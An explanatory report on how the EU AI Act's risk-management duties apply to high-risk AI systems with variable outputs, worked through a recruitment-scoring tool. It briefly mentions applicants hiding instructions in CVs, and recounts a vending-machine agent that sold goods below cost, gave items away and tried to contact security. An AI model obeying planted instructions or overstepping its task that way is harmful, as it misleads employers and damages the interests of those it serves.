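# Risk management obligations for high-risk AI systems with non-deterministic behaviour

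## Which systems the rules cover and who must comply

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages, the last starting in August 2028. The Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others alone. Its strictest requirements are for high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants, score exams or help decide on loans, and those that perform a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks, test the systems, document the results and monitor the systems after release.

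Many of these systems now contain non-deterministic learned models, which can produce different outputs from the same input. A language model that reads one CV twice might score it 71 the first time and 64 the second. This is difficult to reconcile with the Act's methods, which come from the regulation of lifts, toys and pressure vessels, where a product that passes a test should pass it again. The legislators were at least broadly aware of the difficulty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, names "unpredictable model behaviour" among the AI-specific risks that the high-risk requirements address.

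Suppose a software company sells employers a recruitment tool. The tool uses a hosted language model (one that runs on its supplier's servers and is accessed over the internet) to score each job application, and recruiters use the scores to decide whom to interview. Across all customers, the tool scores 100,000 applications a year, so a fault that affects one application in a thousand affects a hundred people a year. The software company did not train the model and may not control when the supplier updates it.

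### Two routes into the high-risk class

The Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk on the basis of EU product safety laws. Annex I lists these laws, which cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale.

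Much depends on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union's 2026 amendments tightened. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The amending regulation excludes systems that serve only user assistance, efficiency, convenience or non-safety quality control, but its next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A provider that describes its system as a convenience feature must therefore still consider what happens when the system goes wrong. For a non-deterministic system, that includes outputs that never came up in testing.

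Annex I has two parts. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. Where the product law is equally strict, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. For products in Section B, which include aircraft, motor vehicles and railways, very little of the Act applies directly, and each sector's own rules are to incorporate its requirements later. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B and require the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

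A system can also be high-risk because of what it is used for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the recruitment tool is clearly covered. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is profiling. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

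Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This test is easy to apply to a product sold for recruitment but harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which can both summarise contracts and rank job applicants. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, including general-purpose ones, in May 2026, but no final version seems to have followed by early December. Such guidelines do not bind courts. Under the Act itself, a business that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's obligations.

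### Provider, deployer and supplier

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider has most of the duties. The deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. In the example, the software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they place AI on the EU market or if people use its outputs in the EU.

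Deployers have fewer duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs under their control. An employer in the example must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. Employers can unintentionally become providers, because Article 25 shifts the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing. It is exempt if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, which benefits sellers of general-purpose systems.

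The company that hosts the language model has duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model, but it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment tool. The amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between it and the software company on the information and access the software company needs. When the same corporate group develops both a model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence over the system, with some exceptions. Separate companies made the recruitment tool and its model, so a national authority supervises the tool.

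### The requirements in brief

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself:

- Article 9: the provider runs a risk management process throughout the system's life, in which it identifies risks, reduces them and judges whether what remains is acceptable.
- Article 10: the data for training, validation and testing must meet quality criteria, including checks for bias.
- Article 11: technical documentation must show, before the system goes on the market, how it meets the requirements.
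- Article 12: the system must automatically record events in logs.
- Article 13: deployers must receive instructions that enable them to interpret the output and use it properly.
- Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system in use, and to disregard or override its output.
- Article 15: the system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attacks, and its performance on all three must be consistent throughout its life.

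Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, which is a written set of policies, procedures and responsibilities for making sure the company meets its other duties.

### Conformity assessment

Before sale or first use, the provider must establish that the system meets the requirements. This check is called a conformity assessment, and who carries it out depends on the kind of system.

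For nearly all Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that its technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool in the EU database. No outside body has to examine the tool unless an authority later asks questions.

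Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need outside assessment. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are the Commission's substitute for those standards. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessment organisation designated by a national authority.

AI in Annex I products goes through the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and that assessment also covers Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. A notified body that already checks medical devices may also check the AI requirements under certain conditions, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Union's amending regulation also introduced codes for the technologies that a notified body is competent to assess. Image processing and generative AI have separate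 codes, and agentic AI comes under "other emerging AI technologies". Separate codes are sensible because an assessor who has tested a classifier of X-ray images may not know how to test a language model.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by a notified body if they have followed harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI system. No set of cited standards covers all of those requirements yet.

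### The origin in product safety law

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many goods through laws that state essential requirements in general terms. Technical standards supply the detail, and the manufacturer declares that the product complies. In 2008, Decision No 768/2008/EC turned this approach into a set of model procedures for later product laws. The AI Act adopts much of this framework, including notified bodies, the declaration of conformity and the CE marking.

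One of those procedures, EU-type examination, illustrates the underlying assumption. A notified body examines a product's design, often together with a specimen that represents the planned production, and the manufacturer then declares that every later unit conforms to that type. The findings apply to later units if the factory makes them alike, and they remain valid over time if the product does not change by itself. Physical goods never meet either condition perfectly, because batches vary and parts wear out. Product law has long dealt with this through production controls, safety margins and maintenance instructions.

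The difficulty with the recruitment tool is variation from one run to the next. Variation between units is hardly a concern, because every employer can use exactly the same copy. A single run that passed a test is weak evidence about the next run, however carefully the tool was produced.

Under the European Union's amending regulation, systems that are on the market before the new rules apply have a grace period. It also covers further units of the same "type and model", as long as the design remains unchanged. This is clear enough for a pump or a scanner, but it is much less clear what counts as a unit of a hosted language model, or whether a recruitment tool's design has changed when the supplier replaces the model behind it.

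The Act regulates AI somewhat differently from conventional products such as lifts. Its definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", and its duties on logging and on monitoring in use make sense only for products whose behaviour a single test cannot establish. But the main check is still an assessment before sale, and the provider has to draw conclusions from it about years of later use.

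### Harmonised standards and where they stand

Harmonised standards are supposed to give engineers the detail that phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" lack. These are European technical standards that recognised standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which work through a joint technical committee, JTC 21. The committee writes a draft, national members collect comments in a public enquiry, and the two bodies adopt a final text. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

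That publication, or citation, creates a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority must start by assuming that a provider who followed the cited standard has met the law. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* states that the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A standard that doesn't cover run-to-run variation therefore gives no presumption on that point. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance by other means must make and defend the whole argument itself.

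European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its update of 21 October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and the extended one of August 2025.

The first standard, EN 18286, sets out requirements and guidance for quality management in organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The standard is useful for Article 17 but can do little for the technical requirements, since a company with exemplary procedures may still sell a tool whose scores vary widely from run to run.

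The standard most directly relevant to Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is still a draft. It went to national members for enquiry in May 2026. Finland's comment period ran from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, *prEN 18228*, 2026). The latest public step was Germany's consultation on a German and English version, which ran from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* project page, does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

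CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part deals with logging, also went to enquiry in May. So did its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, which is planned for publication on 12 January 2027.

How openly these standards are developed is also disputed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the process. This matters because where the law leaves a word like "appropriate" open, the people who draft the standard largely decide what it means in practice.

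### The new dates

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

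According to the regulation, legislators delayed the duties mainly because standards, common specifications and guidance were not ready, and because many member states had been slow to set up the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. The legislators believed that applying the duties on time would have raised compliance costs unjustifiably. Cooley adds that both industry and member states had complained that companies would have to prove compliance without finished benchmarks.

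In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time, while the real problem, excessive demands on high-risk systems, remained. This seems too harsh for the package as a whole, because the transfer of machinery to its own sector's rules and the new duties of suppliers are substantive changes. But she has a point about the core requirements, because the amendments adjust Articles 10, 11 and 17 but leave Articles 9 and 12 to 15 as they were in 2024. The text on risk management and consistent performance is therefore no clearer than before for systems with variable outputs.

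Whether the extra time helps depends largely on when the standards are ready, because the new deadlines are fixed and will apply even if the standards are late. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the cybersecurity standard comes out in January 2027 as planned and takes equally long, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eight months to apply it. The risk management standard has no public release date.

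### Fines

Under the amended wording of Article 99(4), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a provider or deployer that breaches the high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The ceiling of €35 million or 7% applies to the banned practices in Article 5, although people often quote it for high-risk breaches. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

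For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, except for fines over banned practices. If the maker of the recruitment tool is a small company with a turnover of €10 million, it can be fined at most €300,000 for breaching its provider duties. The amendments also introduced penalties for breaching the cooperation and supplier duties in Article 25, at the same level as those for breaches by providers.

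These are maximum amounts. In each case the authority must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and which technical and organisational measures it had in place.

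## Why the same model can give different outputs

People call an AI system "unpredictable" for at least four different reasons. In the case of the recruitment tool, they could mean any of the following:

- Run-to-run variation: the tool scores a CV 71 on one run and 64 on the next.
- Input sensitivity: the score changes when the applicant changes something that should not matter, such as the spacing.
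- Change over time: a CV that scored 71 in March scores 64 in June, because the supplier has updated the model or the software around it.
- Behaviour nobody foresaw: the tool turns out to mark down applicants with two surnames, a pattern that none of its developers thought to look for.

Making the tool deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, would remove run-to-run variation but not the other three problems.

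Input sensitivity would remain because a CV with different spacing is a different input. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites three earlier studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation, capitalisation or the order of examples substantially shifted performance, although the meaning stayed the same.

The supplier could also change the model. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide warns that changes on the company's side can affect outputs, and describes a "system fingerprint" in each response that helps customers notice them. Without such a signal, customers often can't tell whether the model has changed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports weeks of complaints that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had quietly got worse. Anthropic denied making any changes to redirect computing power to other projects.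 Complaints like these are weak evidence, but a customer who hasn't kept a fixed set of test inputs can't check them.

As for the applicants with two surnames, a deterministic tool would mark them down every time.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token takes four steps:

1. The model reads the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
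2. The software converts the scores into probabilities.
3. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This step is called sampling.
4. It adds the token to the text and starts again.

The conversion in step 2 uses a formula called softmax. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose the recruitment tool is writing a comment on an applicant's experience, and only two tokens are in the running: "strong" with a score of 2.0 and "solid" with 1.5. At temperature 1, the probability of "strong" is e<sup>2.0</sup> / (e<sup>2.0</sup> + e<sup>1.5</sup>), or about 62%. Lower temperatures widen the gap:

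| Temperature | "strong" | "solid" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| limit of 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula would divide by zero at a setting of 0, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. Engineers call this greedy sampling.

Lowering the temperature of a high-risk system can make it worse at its task. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the coding model DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For another model, Devstral-2, temperature made no significant difference. A provider therefore has to test how a lower temperature affects its own system's accuracy.

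The random draw can also be made repeatable. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. With a fixed seed and identical probabilities, the software draws the same tokens each time.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

The same prompt often produces different text even with greedy sampling, which involves no random draw, because the model's scores can change slightly from run to run.

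The cause is how computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1004 at each step and rounds it to 1000, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1000 and the second gives 8, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010. The exact sum is 1012. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

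The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain the effect in *CoRun* with a row of four numbers and a chip with two processing units. If the row is alone in the batch, the chip splits it between the units and adds the numbers in pairs. If there are four rows, each unit gets whole rows and adds the numbers in each row from left to right. Both methods are correct and each is faster in its situation, but they can round differently.

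Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that changes in server load were the main reason for variation at temperature 0. The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed, does not cause the variation, because the standard computation of a language model avoids the operations in which that order matters. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests again will return the same results, but a single user controls only one of those requests. An applicant's score from the recruitment tool could therefore depend on how many other people were using the same server.

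Such tiny differences change which token is chosen only when the top two scores are nearly tied. A rounding error would never reverse the order of scores of 2.0 and 1.5. But a long answer contains many choices, some of them very close, and one changed token alters the input for every token after it.

The company tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8.

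The company fixed this by replacing the affected operations with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. To measure the slowdown, the company requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software.

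The experiment is convincing evidence of the cause, because removing the suspected source removed all of the variation. It is weaker evidence of how much variation to expect elsewhere, since it used one model and one open-ended prompt. A tool that outputs only a number might vary much less. The number of distinct texts also doesn't measure errors, since both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct.

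*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of graphics processors (GPUs), as well as batch size, can change a model's responses significantly. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

### What inference software offers in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for inference (running a trained model), vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes for language models, both off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes its mode as a beta, lists the models the developers have tested it on, and warns that it may reduce performance. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page says that its mode also works at temperatures above 0, using a fixed seed.

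These modes do not guarantee determinism for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define determinism strictly, requiring scores to match down to the last bit when the model, configuration, prompt and starting state of the random generator are the same. They varied how the servers processed the same text, for instance by changing the batch size or splitting a long prompt into pieces. Three of the four deterministic configurations they tested gave matching scores every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B.

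The results do not contradict vLLM's documentation, because its list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. The test was also stricter than most users need, because scores can differ slightly without changing the text. A provider that relies on a deterministic mode should still test that mode with its own model, hardware and settings. Qin and colleagues built a server that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models, but it runs on a single GPU and is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

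Speed is the main obstacle to deterministic inference. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant operations cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. Their system keeps the faster operations and holds the batch at a constant size by filling empty places with dummy data. It produced 15% to 324% more text than the batch-invariant approach. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. All 11 had to use the slower operations, and total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why companies mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

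Customers of hosted models have fewer options. OpenAI's guide says that a fixed seed gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, and Microsoft's *Reproducible output* page warns that responses can vary even when the seed and system fingerprint are the same. Some suppliers have removed the settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that version 1.0 of the company's Python library, released in August 2026, dropped the setting too.

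The maker of the recruitment tool therefore probably can't make the tool deterministic as long as it uses a hosted model. The maker could run a downloadable model on its own servers in a deterministic mode and accept the drawbacks. Otherwise it has to measure the variation and design the product to account for it.

One clear benefit of determinism is that it helps the provider of a high-risk system investigate faults. If an applicant complains about a score, the provider can rerun the application and get the same score, provided that it has kept the same model, software and hardware. With ordinary inference, the second run may not reproduce the fault.

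### How one difference changes an agent's path

Small differences have larger consequences in AI agents, which pursue a goal through a sequence of actions and often use software tools. Each action determines what the agent sees next, so the agent can end up working with different information in two runs that begin almost identically.

In a test of coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same model twice at temperature 0 on a task to add a feature to Django, a popular web framework. The model's written reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first run continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the second with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the model then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found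 the right place and solved the task.

Two runs aren't enough to prove that the early difference in wording caused the failure, because many later steps also differed. But the example fits the wider pattern in the study, which covered 60,000 runs. For DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 delayed the first difference between two runs but did not prevent it. The median position of that difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th.

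Other kinds of agents behave similarly. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, found the most variation in complex tasks involving several applications. These tasks have more points where runs can diverge, such as when the agent interprets an ambiguous form field or decides whether to retry a failed step. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) tested a company's system for answering questions from its documents, running each of 739 questions ten times. Most differences began when the system planned what to look up, before it wrote any of the answer.

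A recruitment agent that decides whether to open an applicant's portfolio could vary in the same way. It might read the portfolio in one run but not in another, and the two scores would then be based on different evidence. Deterministic inference would only partly help, because a web search or database query can return different results the second time, which changes the model's input.

### Retraining with another seed

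Training is also partly random, because it usually starts from random values for the model's parameters and presents the examples in random order. A seed controls both, so a developer who changes only the seed gets a different model from the same data and code.

A retrained model may score just as well on the usual test and still behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification, because the training data and the test don't determine which of many equally high-scoring models the developer will get. In one example, they trained several models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The models performed about equally well on ordinary test images, but differed more on images from a type of camera that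 was not represented in the training data.

Versions of the same model can give different outputs because several patterns can lead to the right answer on familiar data. One version of a CV-scoring model might rely mainly on job titles and another on the names of employers. If the two usually go together in the test set, both versions get the same result there. But they give different scores to an applicant with a senior title at a company that was in neither version's training data.

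Outsiders can rarely repeat such experiments on today's largest language models, because a single training run is so expensive. But a company that trains its own small scoring model can fairly cheaply train it with several seeds and compare the versions on unusual applications as well as on the standard test. If the versions disagree about a group of applicants, the company has no good reason, based on the test score alone, to prefer the one it happened to train first.

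Each of these versions may be perfectly deterministic. Running one of them repeatedly on the same CV would never reveal the problem.

### Determinism and predictability

A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. Suppose the recruitment tool always gives a certain CV 71 points, but gives it 64 if the applicant replaces a comma with a semicolon. Both scores are reproducible, but nobody could have predicted the difference without trying it. A fixed seed can hide a similar problem. If one seed always produces 71 and another always produces 64, the choice of seed decides the applicant's score, and a provider who uses only one seed will never notice.

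A deterministic system can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that returned zeros for every request would meet their definition of determinism. In one respect, a deterministic fault is harder to find than a random one, because repeating a question produces the same wrong answer. The fault may also affect the same people each time, as with the applicants who have two surnames.

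Conversely, a random system can have a fairly predictable failure rate, which is the share of runs or decisions in which a defined failure occurs. Suppose the tool processes 100,000 applications a year and misreads employment dates in one in a thousand, at random and independently. The expected number of errors is 100 a year, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the total will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of years. The provider can't predict which applications the tool will misread, but it can plan for about 100 errors, decide whether that number is acceptable and check whether a safeguard reduces it. The estimate holds only while the model and the mix of applications stay roughly the same, and yearly totals will vary more widely if errors tend to occur together.

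## Identifying risks and estimating their probability

Article 9 of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up a risk management system, put it into practice, document it and keep it up to date. "System" here means a way of working rather than a piece of software. The provider must run it for the whole life of the product and review it regularly, so a single risk assessment before launch is not enough. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which carries the current text, lists four steps:

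- (a) Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
- (b) Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- (c) Evaluate other risks that appear in the data from post-market monitoring, which is the provider's systematic collection and review of data on how the system performs in use.
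- (d) Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified under point (a).

Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter, among them non-discrimination, data protection and a fair trial.

### What the provider has to look for

The Act defines neither "known" nor "reasonably foreseeable". A risk should not count as unknown just because nobody at the company had heard of it, so a provider should at least search public incident reports and research on similar systems. Published research shows that a model's output can vary even at temperature 0, so the maker of the recruitment tool could hardly argue that two different scores for one CV were unforeseeable.

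It is harder to say when the provider may stop looking for harms that have never happened. One answer is that the provider should search longer when the possible harm is worse. An economist might instead ask whether another week of searching is likely to prevent enough harm to justify its cost. The two approaches differ most for rare disasters, because a long search for one usually finds nothing.

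The search for risks also has to extend beyond the system. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes risks arising from the interaction between an AI system and its environment. The recruitment tool's environment includes the employer's other software. If that software automatically hides every applicant who scores below 65, an applicant whose score drops from 71 to 64 between two runs is rejected without a recruiter seeing it.

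Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, an employer might use the recruitment tool to choose which existing staff to dismiss. If applicants hide instructions to the model in white text on their CVs, the tool is still reading CVs, as its maker intended, so this risk belongs under point (a).

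Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. An employer's decision to interview only graduates of two universities is therefore outside the tool provider's obligations. Updates to the hosted model are covered even though the model's supplier makes them, because the provider can choose a supplier that keeps old versions available and can test each new version before switching to it.

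Point (d) requires measures only against risks identified under point (a), which covers intended use. It does not mention risks from misuse or risks found through monitoring. Read literally, it would let a provider evaluate the risk that employers use the tool for dismissals and then do nothing about it.

Commentators describe the duty more broadly. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) states that providers must assess the risks under points (a), (b) and (c) and take measures under point (d) to keep the remaining risk acceptable. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes misuse among the risks to assess and does not restrict the measures to intended use.

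The broader reading is well supported by Article 9(5)(a), which calls for eliminating or reducing, as far as technically feasible, the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2. Repeating the process also narrows the gap, because a risk revealed by monitoring in normal use is then known and falls under point (a) in the next round. A provider that relied on the wording of point (d) to ignore foreseeable misuse would run a considerable legal risk.

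### From hazard to harm

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In conventional product safety the harm is usually an injury or damage to property, but under the Act it can also be the violation of a right. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* points out another difference: the risk comes from an AI system's non-deterministic outputs rather than from the product itself.

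A wrong score on a screen causes harm only when someone acts on it, so the provider has to trace the events that lead from a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, to the harm itself. A scenario describes this chain of events.

Suppose the hazard is that the recruitment tool overlooks a qualification listed in a CV. In the scenario, the applicant's score then falls below the employer's cut-off, although it should have been above it, and the recruiter does not notice. The harm is that a qualified person loses the chance of an interview. If the tool overlooks a qualification in 1% of applications, 40% of these errors push a qualified applicant below the cut-off, and recruiters miss half of those cases, the probability of harm per application is:

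$$0.01 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.002$$

The probability of harm is therefore 0.2%. A laboratory test of the tool would measure only the first of the three numbers. The second depends on where employers set the cut-off and the third on how carefully recruiters work, so the provider needs trials with real recruiters or data from use. If recruiters stopped checking, the probability of harm would double to 0.4%, even though the tool had not changed.

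*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) divides the factors that affect the probability of harm into hazard drivers, which raise it, and response drivers, such as preventive measures, which lower it. Severity depends partly on how vulnerable the affected people are. Losing a job interview is worse for someone about to lose a residence permit than for someone with three other offers. Article 9(9) of the AI Act requires providers to consider whether their system is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups.

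The draft standard on AI risk management follows a similar sequence. Its process helps providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the associated risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work, according to the Swedish standards institute's summary, SIS's *Detaljer om förslaget* (2026). It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not cover risks to the organisation itself, according to the Serbian institute's page, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026). A provider therefore can't simply reuse its register of legal and reputational risks.

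### Failures that nobody listed

This method assumes that the provider can list the possible failures in advance and give each a probability. That is fairly realistic for a lift, because engineers know how doors, brakes and cables fail and have decades of records for estimating how often they do.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act also tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries at release and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They consider these assumptions workable for many conventional AI systems but think they fail easily for AI agents.

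The opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A vending machine is not a high-risk system and the losses were trivial, but it is hard to imagine a risk assessment that would have listed the offer to deliver products in person or the order for live fish.

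Published catalogues of AI risks can help a provider identify more risks. Irigoyen and colleagues review several, including the AI Risk Repository, which classifies risks by cause and by subject area, such as discrimination or misinformation. They also find that current assessment methods are often theoretical or specific to one field, and that few have been thoroughly tested in different organisations. A catalogue entry for "discrimination" would remind the maker of the recruitment tool to look for bias, but not to check how the tool treats applicants with two surnames.

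The provider can answer this objection by defining hazards as outcomes, without predicting what leads to them. "The agent sells goods below cost" covers the metal cubes, the discounts and the free console, whatever persuaded the agent in each case. For the recruitment tool, the provider could define hazards such as "a qualified applicant is rejected" or "the tool reveals one applicant's data to another". It could then run the tool many times on realistic applications and count how often each outcome occurs, without needing to know whether a rejection came from a sampling step, a rounding error or a semicolon.

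The approach has limits. Someone still has to think of the outcome, and someone has to decide which applicants were qualified, which experienced recruiters may disagree about. The count applies only to conditions similar to those in the test. It also gives little information about causes, which the provider needs to know to fix the problem.

An average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 200 of its 100,000 applicants a year, and all 200 are among the 1,000 who have two surnames. The overall rate of wrongful rejection is 0.2%, but it is 20% for this group. A provider that measures outcomes therefore has to break the results down by group, and it will think of some groups only after complaints arrive. Defining hazards by outcome makes the method usable for open-ended models, but it also makes the monitoring in point (c) more important than it would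 be for a lift.

### What "probability" can mean

If a system wrongly rejects 0.2% of applications, each applicant has a 99.8% chance of avoiding this error. At 100,000 applications a year, about 200 people will be wrongly rejected. Both figures are correct, but a provider that reports only the individual chance will make the risk look much smaller.

Gasiola and colleagues trace this ambiguity to the choice of event. The probability that a particular interaction causes harm may be very low, while the probability that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is close to 1. The Act does not specify which probability counts. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where a single post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but thousands may add up to a serious effect.

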